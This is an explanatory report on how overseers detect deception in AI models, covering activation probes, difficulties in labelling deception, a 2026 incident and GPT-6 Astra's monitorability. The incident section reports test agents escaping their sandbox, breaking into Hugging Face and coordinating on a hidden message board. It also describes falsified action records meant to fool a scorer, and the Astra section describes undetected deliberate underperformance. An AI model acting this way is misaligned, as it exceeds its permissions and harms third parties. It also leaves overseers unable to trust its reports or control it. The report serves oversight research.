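Every model in this comparison had something hidden, so the results don't include a false alarm rate. An overseer that reported the same ten common suspicions about every model would sometimes be right without having learned anything about the model. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers would need to include some models with nothing hidden and count how often the overseer accused them.

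### Reading internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train it on examples labelled honest or deceptive, so that it learns which patterns in those numbers go with each label.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The best result was for falsification, where the agent gives false information, with an AUROC of 0.979. This means a randomly chosen deceptive example would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

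That sounds close to perfect, but an overseer also has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm, and accepting fewer false alarms means catching less falsification. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns (a turn is one step in the agent's work), the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

The detection rate is per run, while the false alarm rate is per turn. If an honest run has ten turns and errors are independent, a 2% false alarm rate per turn gives the run about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Measured over whole runs, the probe's d′ would be about 1.1, much better than the 0.29 of adults judging children. But if only 10 of 1,000 runs contained a falsification, the probe would catch about six of them and also flag about 181 honest runs. In practice, errors would probably cluster in certain runs, so the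 probe would flag fewer honest runs.

The probe did less well on a wider range of deception. When *AgentDecept* added concealment and equivocation, a combined detector caught 35.9% of the deceptive runs at the 2% rate. Most of the examples were still falsifications, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the probe detects concealment and equivocation.

The runs came from Google's Gemini, but the probe measured the internal activity of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed a replay of each run. This is more like measuring the reaction of someone who reads a transcript than measuring the liar. The practical advantage is that overseers can use the probe without access to Gemini's internals. But it can only detect deception that leaves some trace in the transcript, whereas a probe on the deceiving model might in principle detect information in that model's internal activity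 that never appeared in the transcript.

### Knowing when a model has lied

*AgentDecept* measures how well the probe agrees with a judge's labels. If the judge missed the subtlest falsifications, the true detection rate could be lower. Peeking experiments avoid this problem with a hidden camera, but researchers have no equally simple way to establish what an AI model believes.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that suitable examples don't yet exist, and that this is the main obstacle to progress in detecting deception.

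One difficulty is that behavior can mislead people without being meant to. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be producing a learned response without trying to make Alice believe anything.

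They suggest changing the situation to see whether the behavior changes too. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doubts it, it is probably whining out of habit. Polak and Harris used the same approach with permitted and forbidden toys to check whether children's denials were just a habit. Such tests are easier with AI models, because researchers can rerun a conversation.

Another difficulty is that researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional situation. The model may then be playing a role rather than lying, like an actor who says something false on stage.

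A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues show that a model can contradict what it said elsewhere because the new context seems to have changed its belief. The statement would then be an honest mistake, like that of a child repeating a false memory that an interviewer implanted.

Some researchers avoid the question of intent by testing only whether a model says something it believes to be false. This is closer to how psychologists define a lie, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. Others rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Smith and colleagues accept this as a sound source of labels for models from late 2025, but doubt it will be enough for future ones. They consider the available workarounds useful but insufficient on their own.

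These objections also apply to the games and to *AuditBench*. The Houdinis tried to defeat the Guards because they were instructed to, and the models with hidden behaviors were playing a fictional assistant. Both experiments still measure how well an overseer can get information from an uncooperative model. They are weaker evidence about a model that deceives to pursue its own aims, which might be harder or easier to catch.

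Arguably, intent often doesn't matter. If a model reports that a program passed tests the model never ran, the overseer needs to know, whatever the reason. Smith and colleagues agree that such behavior can do harm, but they think developers can often find it through ordinary testing and correct it. They focus on strategic deception because a strategic deceiver might behave differently during tests.

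### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to its August 2026 technical report, agents in these tests got out of their isolated environment and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass the tests in ways OpenAI had not intended.

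Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But OpenAI had already noticed several signs of trouble.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
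| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of a server that agents used to get software | Staff took the server offline and blocked known weaknesses, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and investigated |

On July 20, staff found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its investigators had independently found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies thus identified the agents by comparing records, without having to judge whether any agent seemed honest.

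Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A better detector would have solved only part of the problem, because on June 27 the security tool worked and staff found the message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI says that even in early July, the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents.

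### What investigators found in the agents' records

The agents' written reasoning contained much clearer evidence than the security alerts. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

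Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored the written reasoning of models its staff used for programming, not of models in research tests like this one. The evidence existed, but no person or system was checking for it at the time.

The incident also involved some deception in the ordinary sense. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsifications METR noticed were small and obvious tests. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR's search missed several cases that were found in other ways, so the true share is probably higher than 7%.

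METR's investigators had almost all the information an overseer could want, including unredacted reasoning, but it was far too much to read in their six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

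These AI analysts were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data, and another described an agent's malicious and deceptive action without making clear that it was either. METR thinks that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their mistakes. It found no case of an analyst lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed one. The overseer's judgment therefore still mattered despite good access, because the analysts could misdescribe evidence they were able to read.

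OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. METR did not assess the company's safeguards, so the claim also lacks independent confirmation.

An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule might have changed the decision on June 27. It also means that a monitor that raises too many false alarms will keep stopping legitimate work.

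### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

This monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what an overseer needs to know. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which was released on September 3, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI document that calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

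OpenAI also tested Astra in situations designed to make it avoid detection. OpenAI's monitors failed to detect when the model deliberately performed badly on evaluations. They also sometimes missed sabotage that testers had asked for, though the overview does not give a rate. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

These tests mostly show what Astra can do when told to avoid detection, not what it tends to do otherwise. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. In a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

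Fewer flags could mean less misbehavior or weaker detection. Suppose the older model misbehaved in 100 tasks and monitors caught 80 of them. If the newer model received 40 flags and monitors still caught 80% of cases, it misbehaved in only 50 tasks. If they caught only 40%, it misbehaved in 100, the same as the older model. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations make it more likely that the improvement is real, but measuring its size requires the detection rate as well as the number of flags.

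OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on written reasoning. *AuditBench* gives some idea of how well such methods work now. Its best method missed the hidden behavior in 42% of runs, and the models were much less capable than Astra.
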